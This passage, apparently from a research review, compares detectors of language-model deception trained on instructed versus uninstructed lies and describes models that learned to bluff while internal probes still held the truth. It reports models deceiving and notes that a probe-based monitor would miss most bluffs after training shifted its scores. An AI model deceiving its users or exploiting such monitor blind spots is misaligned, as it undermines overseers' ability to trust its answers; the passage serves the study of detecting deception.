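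That comparison used few unprompted examples, and some of their labels are doubtful. In one pair, a logistics system reports on the safety of donated goods, and it admits in both the "truthful" and the "deceptive" answer that explosives got past its checks. A detector may be right to score such answers alike, so the comparison probably understates detectors' performance somewhat.

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) found a smaller gap in a model with 70 billion parameters. The best detector trained on instructed deception was 89% accurate on uninstructed deception, compared with 93% for one trained on uninstructed deception. The detector trained on uninstructed deception was 98% accurate on instructed deception. This suggests that uninstructed examples make better training data, but the study covers only one model, and another language model decided which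 uninstructed answers were deceptive.

Detectors trained on instructed lies also often misclassified the type of uninstructed deception, correctly identifying only 16% of fabrications and 39% of omissions. A detector might therefore detect deception but classify a made-up fact as an omission.

In both studies, "uninstructed" means only that nobody told the model to deceive. Neither study traced the deception to a training reward. Bottman and Oblomkov's bluffing models provide a more direct test. Before training, the researchers fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell whether a statement followed from the rules. Ten models that had collapsed into bluffing kept the information they needed to answer honestly, since the probe still ranked a random true case above a random false one 92% to 99% of the time.

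But training had shifted the probe's scores. With its original cutoff, the probe classified 55% to 98% of the false cases as true, the same mistake as in the models' answers. A monitor that looked for conflicts between the probe and the answer would have missed most of the bluffs. Resetting the cutoff could restore much of the probe's accuracy, but the researchers would need new examples from the trained model for which they already knew the truth.
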